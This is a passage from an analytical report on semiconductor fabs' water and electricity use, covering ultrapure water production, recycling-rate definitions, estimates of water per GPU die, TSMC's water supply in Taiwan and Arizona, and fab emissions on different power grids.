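Ion exchange removes most of the remaining salt. The water flows over resin beads that trade hydrogen ions for positive ions such as sodium, and hydroxide ions for negative ones such as chloride. The hydrogen and hydroxide ions combine to form water. When the beads are full, the plant regenerates them with acid and caustic soda, which creates salty wastewater. Some plants replace part of this step with electrodeionisation, which uses an electric field to pull the ions out and requires less chemical regeneration.

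Some small organic molecules remain after these steps. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 185 nanometres breaks them into charged fragments, which another ion-exchange bed removes. The light also produces hydrogen peroxide, which can damage equipment and wafers, so some plants destroy it with a catalyst. Ultrafiltration then removes the last particles, including the remains of bacteria.

The finished water circulates through the fab and back to a tank, then passes through the final treatment steps again. Constant flow limits bacterial growth, and SEMI's draft advises against any dead-end pipe longer than three times its diameter. Ultrapure water also picks up traces of the materials it touches, so fabs usually use pipes made of PVDF, which is a fluoropolymer and therefore a PFAS. In Semiconductor Engineering's *How Semiconductor Fabs Use Water*, the water consultant Slava Libman says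 that preventing this contamination is harder than cleaning the raw water.

### Feed water and electricity

Making a litre of ultrapure water takes 1.4 to 1.6 litres of feed water, according to *Ultrapure Water Systems in Semiconductor Manufacturing Explained*, a page by the equipment supplier Axeon Water. The other 29 to 38 percent of the feed ends up as concentrate or is used to clean filters and resin, although the fab can use some of it elsewhere.

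Hot ultrapure water, which some cleaning steps require, takes far more electricity to produce than cold. Chris Jones of Edwards, a maker of vacuum and abatement equipment, cites SEMI values of 92 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre for hot water and 9 for cold. The difference would warm the water by about 70 degrees Celsius. If a fab heats a tenth of its ultrapure water, the average almost doubles, to 17 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre.

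Some fabs may use less energy per cubic metre of hot ultrapure water. Global Water Intelligence reports that a single tool can use about 30 litres of it a minute and 70 kilowatts of power, or 39 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Recovering heat from used rinse water could explain part of the difference.

### Where the water goes

Manufacturing uses about three quarters of the water in Singapore's fabs, according to the *Best Practice Guide in Water Efficiency* (2022) from PUB, the country's water agency. Scrubbers use 11 percent. Cooling towers use 9 percent according to the guide's text, but 12 percent according to its chart. In NIST's breakdown, manufacturing used only 48 percent and cooling 23 percent. NIST counts purification losses separately, which explains some of the difference, and climate may explain more of it.

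Shares of water consumption are very different, because most rinse water goes back into the fab or to the sewer, whereas cooling towers evaporate water. Semiconductor Engineering identifies this evaporation as the largest true loss. Each kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 litres, so a fab that removed 50 megawatts of heat this way would lose about 1.8 million litres a day.

Evaporation leaves salts behind, so the operator has to drain and replace some of the cooling tower's water. If the salts can reach C times their original concentration, the tower needs C/(C − 1) litres of supply for every litre it evaporates. Raising C from 3 to 7, the minimum that PUB recommends for towers using drinking water, cuts this from 1.5 to 1.17 litres. The fab withdraws less water but consumes the same amount, because the tower still evaporates as much.

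Water is easier to save in scrubbers. Jones estimates that abatement equipment uses more than 98 percent less water when it is switched to idle mode while the process tool is not running.

A hypothetical fab illustrates how the flows fit together:

| Part of the system | Water in (m³ a day) | Water out (m³ a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | 6,000 from the city; 4,000 recovered rinse water | 7,000 ultrapure water; 3,000 concentrate |
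| Production tools | 7,000 ultrapure water | 5,600 lightly used; 1,400 heavily contaminated |
| Cooling towers and scrubbers | 1,600 recovered rinse water; 1,000 concentrate | 2,000 vapour; 600 salty water |
| Wastewater treatment | 1,400 from tools; 2,000 concentrate; 600 from towers and scrubbers | 4,000 to the sewer |

This fab withdraws 6,000 cubic metres of water a day and consumes 2,000. Its tools use 7,000, more than the fab withdraws, because some of the water is reused. A report could give any of these three figures as the fab's "water use".

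Industry totals are ambiguous in the same way. SEMI's *Ripple Effects* (2025) puts the industry's annual water consumption at about 264 billion gallons, or a trillion litres. Jones gives the same figure for the industry's water use, alongside a chart of withdrawals. If the figure refers to withdrawals, consumption is much lower. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) gives a range of 200 to 450 billion litres.

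### One fab, several recycling rates

Separate drains also make it cheaper to recover water. PUB suggests that rinse water with a conductivity below 10 microsiemens per centimetre needs only filtration before reuse. Acid wastewater above 8,000 microsiemens goes to treatment instead, as does wastewater with more than about 2,000 milligrams of fluoride per litre. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC sorts wastewater in its newer fab areas into as many as 27 categories, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

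Manufacturing Dive reports that chip plants often send recovered water to scrubbers and cooling towers, where it never touches a wafer. Returning it to the purification plant is riskier because small uncharged molecules can build up with each pass. A manager at the water treatment company Ovivo told Semiconductor Engineering that chipmaking is "still, for the most part, a single-pass industry".

This makes it important to know what a recycling rate counts. PUB divides all recycled water by the sum of recycled and supplied water. Other companies report only process water. The hypothetical fab could choose among these figures:

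| Definition | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All recycled water as a share of recycled plus supplied water | 6,600 ÷ 12,600 | 52% |
| Rinse water returned to purification as a share of ultrapure water used | 4,000 ÷ 7,000 | 57% |
| All recovered rinse water as a share of ultrapure water used | 5,600 ÷ 7,000 | 80% |
| All recycled water relative to supplied water | 6,600 ÷ 6,000 | 110% |

The fab could therefore report either 52 or 80 percent for the same water savings. Counting water each time it passes through a scrubber would widen the range further. If 20,000 cubic metres a day circulated through the scrubbers and the fab counted all of it as recycled, PUB's formula would give 82 percent instead of 52.

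UMC's published figures show a similar gap. Its Singapore fab recycled 61 percent of its water in 2018 by PUB's definition, while the company as a whole reports a rate of 84.3 percent for process water. The figures cover different sites and probably different years, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. PUB found that Singapore's wafer fabs recycled 45 percent of their water on average, with a range of 23 to 65 percent. It contrasted this with the more than 75 percent expected of whole plants in Taiwan's science parks.

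Much higher recycling rates probably apply to only part of a fab. IEEE Spectrum's *Scarcity Drives Fabs to Wastewater Recycling* reports that Gradiant's technology lets chip plants recycle 98 percent of their water, which would cut a daily intake of 10 million gallons to 200,000. But wastewater treatment can't recover water that has evaporated. In the hypothetical fab, a third of the intake evaporates, so recycling all the wastewater would cut intake by only two thirds. Cutting it further would require generating less heat or using a different kind of cooling.

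Reclaimed water can also be confused with recycled water. A fab that buys treated municipal wastewater spares the drinking water supply, but it has not recycled any of its own water. UMC's Singapore fab got 97.6 percent of its supply from reclaimed water in 2024, a share that a fab could reach with a recycling rate of zero.

Recycling can also save money. PUB estimates that recycling has an operating cost of 0.20 to 1.40 Singapore dollars per cubic metre, compared with 2.33 for the reclaimed water it sells. PUB also recommends replacing wet etching with plasma etching where possible, but this could increase emissions of fluorinated gases.

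### Litres per wafer and per square centimetre

Published figures for water per wafer vary widely, and some are old. MKS's *Ultrapure Water for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, another supplier's page, cites a 2011 industry roadmap that gives 7 litres of ultrapure water per square centimetre. The same page gives up to 3,000 cubic metres a day for a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, each 200 millimetres across, which is about 14 litres per square centimetre, twice the roadmap figure. Axeon Water's figures are also inconsistent, since 5,600 litres per 200-millimetre wafer is far more than its range of 4.5 to 7 litres per square centimetre would imply.

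*ThirstyFLOPS* (Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues, 2025), a model of the water footprint of supercomputers, gives values by node, from 5.9 at 28 nm to 14.2 at 3 nm. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses 12.33 litres per square centimetre for TSMC. That figure appears to come from a chart in Jones's article that shows whole countries' withdrawals, including water for cooling and scrubbers.

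| Figure | Litres per cm² | Litres per 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 roadmap, ultrapure water | 7 | 4,900 |
| MKS, example fab | up to 14 | up to 10,100 |
| Axeon Water, by area | 4.5–7 | 3,200–4,900 |
| Axeon Water, by wafer | 18 | 12,600 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 28 nm | 5.9 | 4,200 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 3 nm | 14.2 | 10,000 |
| Morrison and colleagues, withdrawals | 12.33 | 8,700 |

The increase from 28 nm to 3 nm is plausible because newer chips go through more cleaning steps. Abachy's *semiconductor industry faces water shortage risk* cites S&P data showing that TSMC's water consumption per unit grew 35 percent when the company moved to 16 nm in 2015. The suppliers' figures are less useful for recent chips because they are for 200-millimetre wafers, which fabs mostly use for older nodes.

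### The ThirstyFLOPS formula

Jiang and colleagues calculate the water needed to make a processor as follows:

Water per processor = (die area ÷ yield) × (UPW + PCW + WPA)

UPW is ultrapure water, PCW is process cooling water and WPA is the water that power stations consume to generate the fab's electricity. The paper lists all three in litres, but the formula works only if they are in litres per unit of area, presumably square centimetres. The default yield is 87.5 percent. Packaging adds 0.6 litres per integrated circuit. The model multiplies capacity by 0.8 litres per gigabyte for DRAM and by 0.022 litres per gigabyte for solid-state drives.

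Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, has a processor die of 8.14 square centimetres. Dividing by the default yield gives 9.3 square centimetres of wafer per working die. At the 3 nm value, which is probably somewhat high for the H100's older process, making the die takes 132 litres of ultrapure water. The H100's 80 gigabytes of memory add 64 litres. If the memory value is for conventional DRAM, and HBM takes three times as much wafer per bit, as Micron estimates, the memory takes 192 litres, more than the processor.

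The amount of water used to generate electricity depends heavily on the grid. Among the supercomputer sites that Jiang and colleagues studied, it ranged from 1.52 litres per kilowatt-hour in Illinois to a peak of 10.59 in Italy, where hydropower reservoirs lose water to evaporation. If a fab used 2 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre, these values would add 28 to 197 litres to the water footprint of an H100 die. A fab that switched from gas to hydropower could lower its carbon footprint but raise its water footprint.

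The formula also mixes water used with water consumed. Jiang and colleagues define a water footprint as consumption, meaning withdrawal minus discharge, yet their formula includes all the ultrapure water a wafer needs, most of which leaves the fab as wastewater or is reused. WPA, by contrast, is water that power stations consume. The sum therefore probably overstates consumption in the fab, but it is not a withdrawal figure either, because it leaves out the extra feed water that purification requires.

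Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that water modelling is at an early stage and emphasise comparisons over absolute values. They estimate that GPUs account for 67 percent of the water used to make the American supercomputer Polaris. For Frontier, which has a very large hard-drive system, they attribute more of the water to memory and storage than to the processors.

### Testing 0.003 litres per GPU-hour

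Morrison and colleagues spread the water used to make an H100 over four years of operation, which gives 0.003 litres per GPU-hour. Over 35,040 hours, this rounded rate comes to 105 litres per GPU. The unrounded total is about 103 litres, made up of 100.4 for the die (8.14 square centimetres at 12.33 litres per square centimetre) and 2.2 for mining rare earths.

The mining figure is about 100 times too high for the stated inputs, though the error hardly affects the total. Morrison and colleagues assume that an H100 weighs as much as its share of a 125-gram wafer, or 2 grams, and that 0.1 percent of this is rare earths. At 11 litres of water per gram of rare earths, mining would use 0.02 litres. Their result matches a rare earth content of 10 percent.

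Leaving out wasted silicon matters more. A wafer yields about 63 H100 dies, whose combined area is only 73 percent of the wafer. The rest is mostly at the edge, where no complete die fits. The fab rinses that area too, as well as every die that fails. Dividing the water for a whole wafer by the number of good dies gives higher results:

| Method | Litres per H100 die | Litres per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
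| Die area only | 100 | 0.0029 |
| Wafer divided by all 63 dies | 138 | 0.0039 |
| Wafer divided by good dies, 87.5% yield | 158 | 0.0045 |
| Wafer divided by good dies, 44% yield | 312 | 0.0089 |

The last row assumes one defect per ten square centimetres and no salvaged dies, which is probably too pessimistic because Nvidia can salvage many flawed H100 dies. With a yield of 87.5 percent and the two estimates for memory, the total is 222 to 350 litres, or 0.006 to 0.010 litres per GPU-hour. The published figure is therefore probably too low by a factor of two to three, even before adding the water used to generate the fab's electricity.

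An error of this size would barely change the conclusions of the studies that use the figure. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) applies it to the development of the Olmo 3 language models and attributes 40 of 15,887 cubic metres of water, or 0.25 percent, to hardware. Power stations consumed nearly all the rest to generate electricity for the computers. Tripling the hardware figure would raise its share to about 0.75 percent.

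According to Schön and colleagues, the French AI company Mistral attributed a much larger share, 5 percent, of its model's water footprint to hardware. For hardware to reach 5 percent in the Olmo 3 calculation, making each GPU would have to take about 2,200 litres of water, some 20 times the published figure. Yield and memory explain only a small part of this gap. Mistral may have counted complete servers and the water used to generate the fabs' electricity. Or its computers may have needed less water to run, which would raise the hardware's share even if manufacturing used the same amount.

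## TSMC's water supply in Taiwan and Arizona

The harm from a fab's water use depends on where and when it draws the water. TSMC, which makes processors for Nvidia, Apple and many other firms, has fabs in Taiwan and in Phoenix, Arizona. Taiwan gets plenty of rain but can run short of water when typhoons fail to arrive, while Phoenix is in a desert.

### Five years of growth

TSMC withdrew 149.9 million cubic metres of water in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2021. The table combines data from *A Practitioner of Green Power*, a chapter of TSMC's 2025 sustainability report, with total withdrawals from the company's climate and nature report.

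| Million cubic metres | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total withdrawal | 82.8 | 105.0 | 113.6 | 128.7 | 149.9 |
| Tap water | 82.8 | 104.6 | 101.0 | 109.2 | 127.1 |
| Remainder, mostly reclaimed wastewater | 0 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| Wastewater discharged | 55.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 97.7 |
| Consumption (withdrawal minus discharge) | 27.8 | 34.1 | 37.6 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
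| **Litres per wafer-layer** | 119.9 | 137.3 | 176.4 | 161.0 | 153.3 |

Reclaimed water made up 18 percent of the water supplied to TSMC's Taiwan fabs in 2025. It has slowed the growth in their demand for tap water but not stopped it. Their tap water use rose by 14.3 million cubic metres that year, more than four times the increase in reclaimed water.

Consumption nearly doubled in four years. TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index* gives a much higher figure for 2024, 116.8 million cubic metres compared with 42.7 million in the table. The company apparently calculates consumption by subtracting only its overseas sites' wastewater from its total withdrawal, since the difference between the two figures nearly matches its subsidiaries' discharge in each year from 2022 to 2024.

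TSMC measures water efficiency in litres per wafer-layer, counting a wafer once for every patterned layer. It used 28 percent more water per wafer-layer in 2025 than in 2021. It had aimed to be 2.7 percent below its 2010 level but ended up 8.8 percent above it. TSMC attributes the increase to new fabs, which use water while they qualify their equipment but produce few wafers. These fabs accounted for about 20 percent of its tap water use. Without them, the company would have used 122.3 litres per wafer-layer, which is below the 2010 level but above the 119.9 litres for all its fabs in 2021.

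TSMC made the equivalent of about 17 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2024 and withdrew roughly 7,600 litres of water per wafer, or 10.7 litres per square centimetre. This average covers old and new nodes and includes water used for cooling and scrubbers. It is well within the published range of 4.5 to 18 litres per square centimetre.

### The drought of 2021

Taiwan's reservoirs depend on typhoons. In 2020, for the first time since 1964, no typhoon made landfall during the rainy season (The Japan Times, 2021). Many of the reservoirs were also old and clogged with silt, which left less room for water, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan’s Tech Industry Development* (2021).

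As the drought worsened, the Second Baoshan Reservoir near TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu fell to 14.6 percent of capacity. TSMC began trucking in small tanker loads of water, which it called a "pressure test", according to DV Hardware's *Droughts force TSMC to truck in water*. Its competitors UMC and Vanguard also signed contracts with trucking firms.

The government seeded clouds, reduced water pressure and built a desalination plant in Hsinchu and a pipeline from the rainier north. Its most sweeping measure, the Star Tribune reported, was to halt irrigation on 183,000 acres (74,000 hectares), about a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land.

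On 6 April 2021 the authorities cut water supplies by 15 percent for companies in two science parks in Taichung, where TSMC and Micron have fabs. They also cut off non-industrial users in Taichung and Miaoli County for two days a week. TSMC's headquarters faced no further restrictions at that point, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers’ water supplies cut as drought threatens island’s reserves*. As the drought continued, some reservoirs fell below 5 percent of capacity, and rationing affected more than a million households and businesses, according to Interconnected Risks' *Taiwan drought*. The economy ministry prepared to raise the industrial cut to 17 percent, but heavy rain in June ended the shortage.

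TSMC reported no lost production. *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use* (Barrett, 2021) quotes company statements saying so from February through May, and TSMC lists zero days of interruption from climate disasters for the whole year. The company set aside 800 million Taiwan dollars (28.6 million US dollars) for trucked water, according to Eco-Business' *Thirsty tech*. That was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue.

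Farmers fared much worse, although the government compensated them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Diverts Water From Farmers to Chip Makers Amid Historic Drought*, Wang Yi-Feng, deputy director of Taiwan's Water Resources Agency, argued that irrigating the fields and leaving chipmakers short of water would have been a "lose-lose" because yields would have been low anyway. Tian Shou-shi, a rice grower, told a reporter, "TSMC and those semiconductor guys, they don't feel any of this at all."

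### New sources of water

Taiwan had last halted irrigation on a large scale in 2015, and before that in 2004. In April 2021, the civil engineer You Jiing-yun told The Japan Times that a repeat within two or three years would mean Taiwan had entered an era of major shortages. Two years later, the Zengwen reservoir near Tainan was down to 11 percent of capacity (Michigan Public, 2023).

TSMC has since turned to sources that depend less on rain. Its own plant in Tainan's science park treats wastewater for use in fabs, and TSMC plans to expand it to 30,000 cubic metres a day by 2028. A plant at Qiaotou was due to start supplying 25,500 cubic metres a day to a fab in Kaohsiung in 2026. That is more than the 19,000 cubic metres of tap water that TSMC used there each day in 2025, although the site is still growing. Reclaimed water can also be easier to purify than tap water. TSMC found that it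 contained less organic carbon and salt, and used over 20 percent less of certain chemicals to make ultrapure water from it.

Since September 2025, TSMC's reclaimed water total has included water used by other factories. These factories are near a plant in Rende and use its water under an exchange scheme similar to renewable energy certificates. The scheme accounted for 0.8 million cubic metres in 2025. It may save tap water in the region, but it does not change the water supply to TSMC's fabs.

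In 2025 TSMC signed contracts for another 136,000 cubic metres of desalinated water a day, nearly half of its Taiwan fabs' current tap water use. If desalination takes 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, this supply would need about 170 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.6 percent of TSMC's electricity use.

Repairing pipes could save a similar amount. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS 000249 TSMC Taichung Fab 15 2021 CERTIFICATION REPORT* (2021) gives a tap-water leakage rate of 19.67 percent for 2017 and a target of 10 percent for 2031. The same reduction in central Taiwan, where the supply is 1.6 million cubic metres a day, would save about 155,000 cubic metres a day, 2.5 times what TSMC uses there.

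For emergencies, each fab keeps two days' supply in tanks and can get up to 20 percent of its water from trucks and other sources. That is enough to make up for a 15 or 17 percent cut. But at Hsinchu's current rate of use, 20 percent would be almost 1,000 loads of 20 cubic metres a day, which would be difficult to keep up for months.

### Phoenix: planned and actual demand

TSMC's first Arizona fab is in production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would start moving into the second in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. The company celebrated the groundbreaking of its fifth fab there on 4 December 2026, according to *TSMC Investment Celebrated, Set To Make Arizona “Silicon Desert”* (Borrajero, 2026).

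TSMC's first three Arizona fabs will need a combined 16.4 million gallons (62,000 cubic metres) of water a day, according to a projection in Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). Current use is less certain. 凤凰网's *耗水大户台积电没人骂，用水更少的AI数据中心为何惹毛美国人？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge, gives about 4.75 million gallons a day, which is probably the demand before recycling. At the site's 65 percent recycling rate, the fab would have to buy only about 1.7 million gallons a day.

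TSMC's data allow a rough check of the estimate of 1.7 million gallons a day for Arizona. The company's two 2025 reports differ by 2.6 million cubic metres in the tap water they attribute to subsidiaries, and only the report with the higher figure lists Arizona. If Arizona explains the difference, the site bought about 1.9 million gallons a day, which is close to the estimate. But the same comparison gives Arizona 1.1 million cubic metres for 2024, when TSMC's withdrawals in water-stressed regions rose by 4.7 million. Either other sites caused most of that rise or the estimate for Arizona is too low.

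#### The reclamation plant

Orion Investment Real Estate's *Managing Arizona's most precious resource* describes how the fab currently uses recycled water in its chillers and scrubbers and sends treated wastewater back to Phoenix's municipal system. In August 2025 TSMC broke ground on a 15-acre plant that will purify wastewater enough for it to be made into ultrapure water again. The plant will remove the salts and concentrate the contaminants into a small waste stream. According to Real Estate Daily News, engineers could not finish designing it until the first fab had produced representative wastewater to analyse.

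The plant will serve the first two fabs when it opens in 2028, with room to expand. Hupka (2025) reported that TSMC would then recycle 85 percent of its water, and eventually 90 percent or more. The table below shows how TSMC's water purchases would change if the projected 16.4 million gallons is demand before recycling. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the company announced at least four more fabs in July 2026. The right-hand column adds four fabs, assuming each needs as much water as the average of the first three.

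| Recycling rate | Three fabs (million gallons a day) | Seven fabs (million gallons a day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 38.3 |
| 65 percent | 5.7 | 13.4 |
| 85 percent | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 90 percent | 1.6 | 3.8 |

Even with 90 percent recycling, seven fabs would buy about twice as much water as the single fab does now. Hupka notes that TSMC's recycling rates leave out evaporation, so actual purchases would be higher.

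Recycling more wastewater at the fab saves Phoenix less water than it cuts from the fab's purchases, because the fab also sends less wastewater back to the city. Phoenix plans to produce up to 80 million gallons of purified wastewater a day by 2033, according to Real Estate Daily News. If the city would have reused the fab's wastewater anyway, on-site recycling mainly shifts the treatment from the city to the fab.

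#### The city's supply and the Colorado River

The terms on which Phoenix supplies TSMC will matter most in a shortage. If the city guarantees TSMC a fixed volume, other users will have to absorb the cuts, whereas a fixed share of the available water would spread the cuts across all users, including TSMC. A Phoenix official named Campbell told Fortune (2024) that "water is not infinite" but that the city could supply more projects as long as they met its expectations.

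Since then, the outlook for the Colorado River has worsened. 凤凰网 reports that Arizona's allocation will fall by nearly 30 percent. Phoenix's mayor, Kate Gallego, planned to use the December groundbreaking to press for the state's share of the river, according to Focal News' *Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego to Join Trump at TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026).

Projects that use more water don't necessarily face more public opposition. Residents near Tucson have protested against Project Blue, a data centre whose developer plans to pump 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. TSMC buys 1.7 million gallons a day for its first Arizona fab, reaching that total in under three weeks, yet the state has largely welcomed the fab.

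### A small share or a growing burden?

Defenders of the fabs point out that farming uses far more water. It accounts for about 70 percent of Arizona's water use and most of Taiwan's. If a rice crop needs a metre of water over the season, the fields idled by the irrigation halt would have taken up to 740 million cubic metres, about ten times what TSMC's Taiwan fabs used in all of 2021. TSMC also discharges 65 percent of the water it withdraws, which others may be able to reuse.

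Critics reply that fabs add demand that cannot easily be reduced in a dry year, and that they get priority when supply runs short. Local figures support them more than national ones do:

| Science park | TSMC's tap water (m³ a day) | Regional supply (m³ a day) | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 98,000 | 660,000 | 14.8% |
| Tainan | 120,000 | 970,000 | 12.4% |
| Central Taiwan | 62,000 | 1,600,000 | 3.9% |
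| Nanzih (Kaohsiung) | 19,000 | 1,680,000 | 1.1% |

In Hsinchu, TSMC used 63,000 cubic metres of water a day in 2019, just over 10 percent of the supply from the two local reservoirs. Its use has since grown by more than half. If Hsinchu's supply fell by a third and TSMC's demand stayed the same, its share would rise to 22 percent. Treated wastewater would hardly help, because it flows into rivers downstream of the reservoirs and does not refill them.

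Because farming uses such a large share of the water, it is also the easiest place to find more in an emergency. A farmer can skip a season and receive compensation, while a fab that loses its water may ruin wafers that have been in production for months. This is a reasonable argument for giving fabs priority, and they already have it. In 2021 the idled fields lost all their irrigation and many households lost two days of water a week, while chipmakers in Taichung lost 15 percent of their supply and could replace it by truck. Fabs use a small share of Taiwan's water as a whole, but that figure is misleading for Hsinchu and Tainan. Arizona has not yet had a shortage severe enough to show who would get priority there.

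Singapore has less conflict over water because it has very little farming and sells large amounts of reclaimed wastewater to industry. UMC's fab there relies almost entirely on reclaimed water, which provides only 18 percent of TSMC's supply in Taiwan. However, TSMC recycles more water within its own fabs. As Singapore's water agency defines it, TSMC's recycling rate was 68 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 45 percent for Singapore's wafer fabs. CNA's *Semiconductor firms, data centres in Singapore step up efforts* (2026) reports that chipmakers there are now trying to save more water.

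### Making a litre count for more in a dry place

A total in cubic metres treats water from a rainy region and a desert as equal. Scarcity weighting corrects this by multiplying consumption in each river basin by a factor for local scarcity:

Weighted use = consumption in basin 1 × factor 1 + consumption in basin 2 × factor 2 + …

In AWARE, a method common in life cycle assessment, the factor depends on how much water remains per square metre of a basin after people and ecosystems have met their needs. A basin with a tenth of the world average left gets a factor of 10, so 1,000 litres consumed there count as 10,000. The factors range from 0.1 to 100.

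Weighting can change which sites matter most. TSMC's index implies that the company consumed about 1.4 million cubic metres in regions of high water stress in 2024, or 3 percent of the 42.7 million in the first table. If each litre there counted 20 times and each litre elsewhere once, these regions would make up 40 percent of the weighted total.

The factors usually reflect long-term averages, so they can miss a drought in a normally wet place. TSMC assesses its sites with a World Resources Institute tool that also relies largely on long-term data. The tool rates Arizona as high-risk and all the Taiwan sites as low or medium-low, although TSMC had to truck in water in Taiwan. The analyst must also choose the right basin. Phoenix brings in much of its water from the Colorado River, so a factor based only on the fab's address could be wrong.

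TSMC's main water target, to be "water positive" by 2040, has no such weighting. It means returning or replacing at least as much water as the company withdraws. TSMC reported 21 percent for 2025. The reclaimed water, the Rende exchange and 8 million cubic metres of groundwater recharge in Kumamoto, Japan, add up to 31.5 million cubic metres, which is 21 percent of total withdrawal. A quarter of that water is in Kumamoto, where it cannot relieve a shortage in Hsinchu or Phoenix.

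A project on Arizona's Verde River, which TSMC planned to complete in 2026, would at least help the region where the company uses water. It replaces an open earthen canal with a pipe to prevent seepage and evaporation. Some of the seepage may have been replenishing groundwater, though, so the net gain could be smaller than the volume the pipe saves.

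## Electricity and site-wide emissions: Micron's planned plant in New York

For most chipmakers, purchased electricity causes more emissions than escaped process gases. As with water, the harm depends on where the fab is, because a kilowatt-hour can cause several times the emissions on one grid that it does on another. Micron's planned plant in Clay, near Syracuse, is a useful case because US law required a public estimate of its emissions before construction.

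### Where a fab's electricity goes

Process tools and their vacuum pumps typically use around half of a fab's electricity, and cooling and cleanroom air handling use roughly another third. The rest goes to gas supply, water purification, exhaust treatment and smaller uses. The split varies with the climate, the product and the age of the building.

Etching, many deposition steps and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography take place in a vacuum. Operators usually keep the pumps running between wafers because a restart could contaminate the chamber. An idle tool can therefore use much of the power it uses when processing wafers.

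An EUV scanner uses more electricity than any other single machine in a chip plant. A powerful laser turns droplets of tin into plasma, which emits the ultraviolet light. Each mirror on the way to the wafer absorbs about 30 percent of this light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors. If a scanner draws 1.2 megawatts and exposes 160 wafers an hour, each exposure uses 7.5 kilowatt-hours, and a wafer that needs 20 exposures uses 150 kilowatt-hours. That is a noticeable share of the electricity needed to make a wafer, but other equipment uses most of the total.

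Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. A chiller that removes five kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses adds 20 percent to the load of the machines it cools, so saving electricity in a tool also saves some in the cooling plant. The power that cleanroom fans use rises with roughly the cube of the air speed. Slowing the air by 20 percent therefore cuts fan power almost in half, but the fab has to make sure that the slower air still carries particles away.

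Ultrapure water takes a smaller share of the electricity. Purifying 4,900 litres per wafer uses 44 to 83 kilowatt-hours, at 9 to 17 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre depending on how much of the water the fab heats. Nitrogen takes a similar share. If separating a cubic metre from air takes 0.25 kilowatt-hours, supplying 50,000 cubic metres an hour needs 12.5 megawatts. Burner-based abatement uses little electricity but burns natural gas.

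### Kilowatt-hours per wafer

ACT, a carbon model that Udit Gupta and colleagues published in 2022, contains electricity figures by node. Multiplying them by the area of a 300-millimetre wafer gives:

| Node | Kilowatt-hours per cm² | Kilowatt-hours per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 0.90 | 640 |
| 14 nm | 1.20 | 850 |
| 7 nm without EUV | 1.52 | 1,070 |
| 7 nm with EUV | 2.15 | 1,520 |
| 5 nm | 2.75 | 1,940 |

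TSMC's emissions allow a rough comparison with a real company. TSMC's *Climate-related Information of Listed Companies* gives Scope 2 emissions of 10.96 million tonnes for 2024, all of them in Taiwan. I-Connect007's *TSMC Commits to Ambitious Carbon Reduction Path* puts renewable energy at just over 14 percent of the company's use that year. With Taiwan's official grid factor of 0.474 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, TSMC's total electricity use was:

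10.96 billion kg ÷ (0.474 × 0.86) ≈ 27 billion kilowatt-hours

This is about 1,600 kilowatt-hours for each of 17 million wafers, or 2.2 per square centimetre. TSMC makes many wafers at older nodes, so the model would predict a lower average. Part of the difference comes from packaging plants, offices, and new fabs, which use power before they produce much.

### TSMC's direct and purchased emissions

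In 2025 TSMC emitted 2.2 million tonnes of CO2e directly and 11.1 million through purchased energy, which made up 84 percent of the two combined. TSMC says renewable energy covered 11.4 percent of the electricity at its Taiwan fabs. Assuming the same grid factor, those fabs would have used about 26 billion kilowatt-hours.

Direct emissions rose 21 percent in 2025, while Scope 2 emissions rose less than 2 percent. That year's count added new fabs, but the one in Arizona contributed only 29,000 tonnes of direct emissions. Renewable purchases and a cleaner grid can offset the emissions from growing electricity use, but not those from escaped gases.

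TSMC reports zero Scope 2 emissions for every overseas subsidiary because it matches all their electricity use with renewable energy. I-Connect007 describes the overseas operations as net-zero for both Scope 1 and Scope 2 since 2022. But TSMC's table lists 300,000 tonnes of direct (Scope 1) emissions from these sites in 2025, so that description can be true only if TSMC subtracts carbon offsets.

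Chao's *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway* reports that TSMC aims to cut its combined Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 31 percent from 2025 to 2030. TSMC also plans to get 60 percent of its electricity from renewable sources by 2030. If the Taiwan fabs reach that share and direct emissions stay level, TSMC could use almost 40 percent more electricity in Taiwan and still meet the emissions target. The renewable target is harder to meet because, even without growth, the fabs would need another 13 billion kilowatt-hours of renewable power a year. A large contract TSMC signed jointly with its suppliers provides an average of 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

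### The same wafer on three grids

The table below shows emissions for a wafer that needs 1,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, including 107 kilograms of direct emissions, TSMC's average for 2024. The emission factor for South Korea's electricity is approximate, and the one for upstate New York comes from the Micron estimate discussed below.

| Source of electricity | kg CO2e per kilowatt-hour | From electricity (kg per wafer) | With direct emissions (kg per wafer) | Direct share |
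|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's grid | 0.474 | 711 | 818 | 13% |
| South Korea's grid | 0.42 | 630 | 737 | 15% |
| Upstate New York's grid | 0.145 | 218 | 325 | 33% |
| Gas-fired power station | 0.37 | 555 | 662 | 16% |

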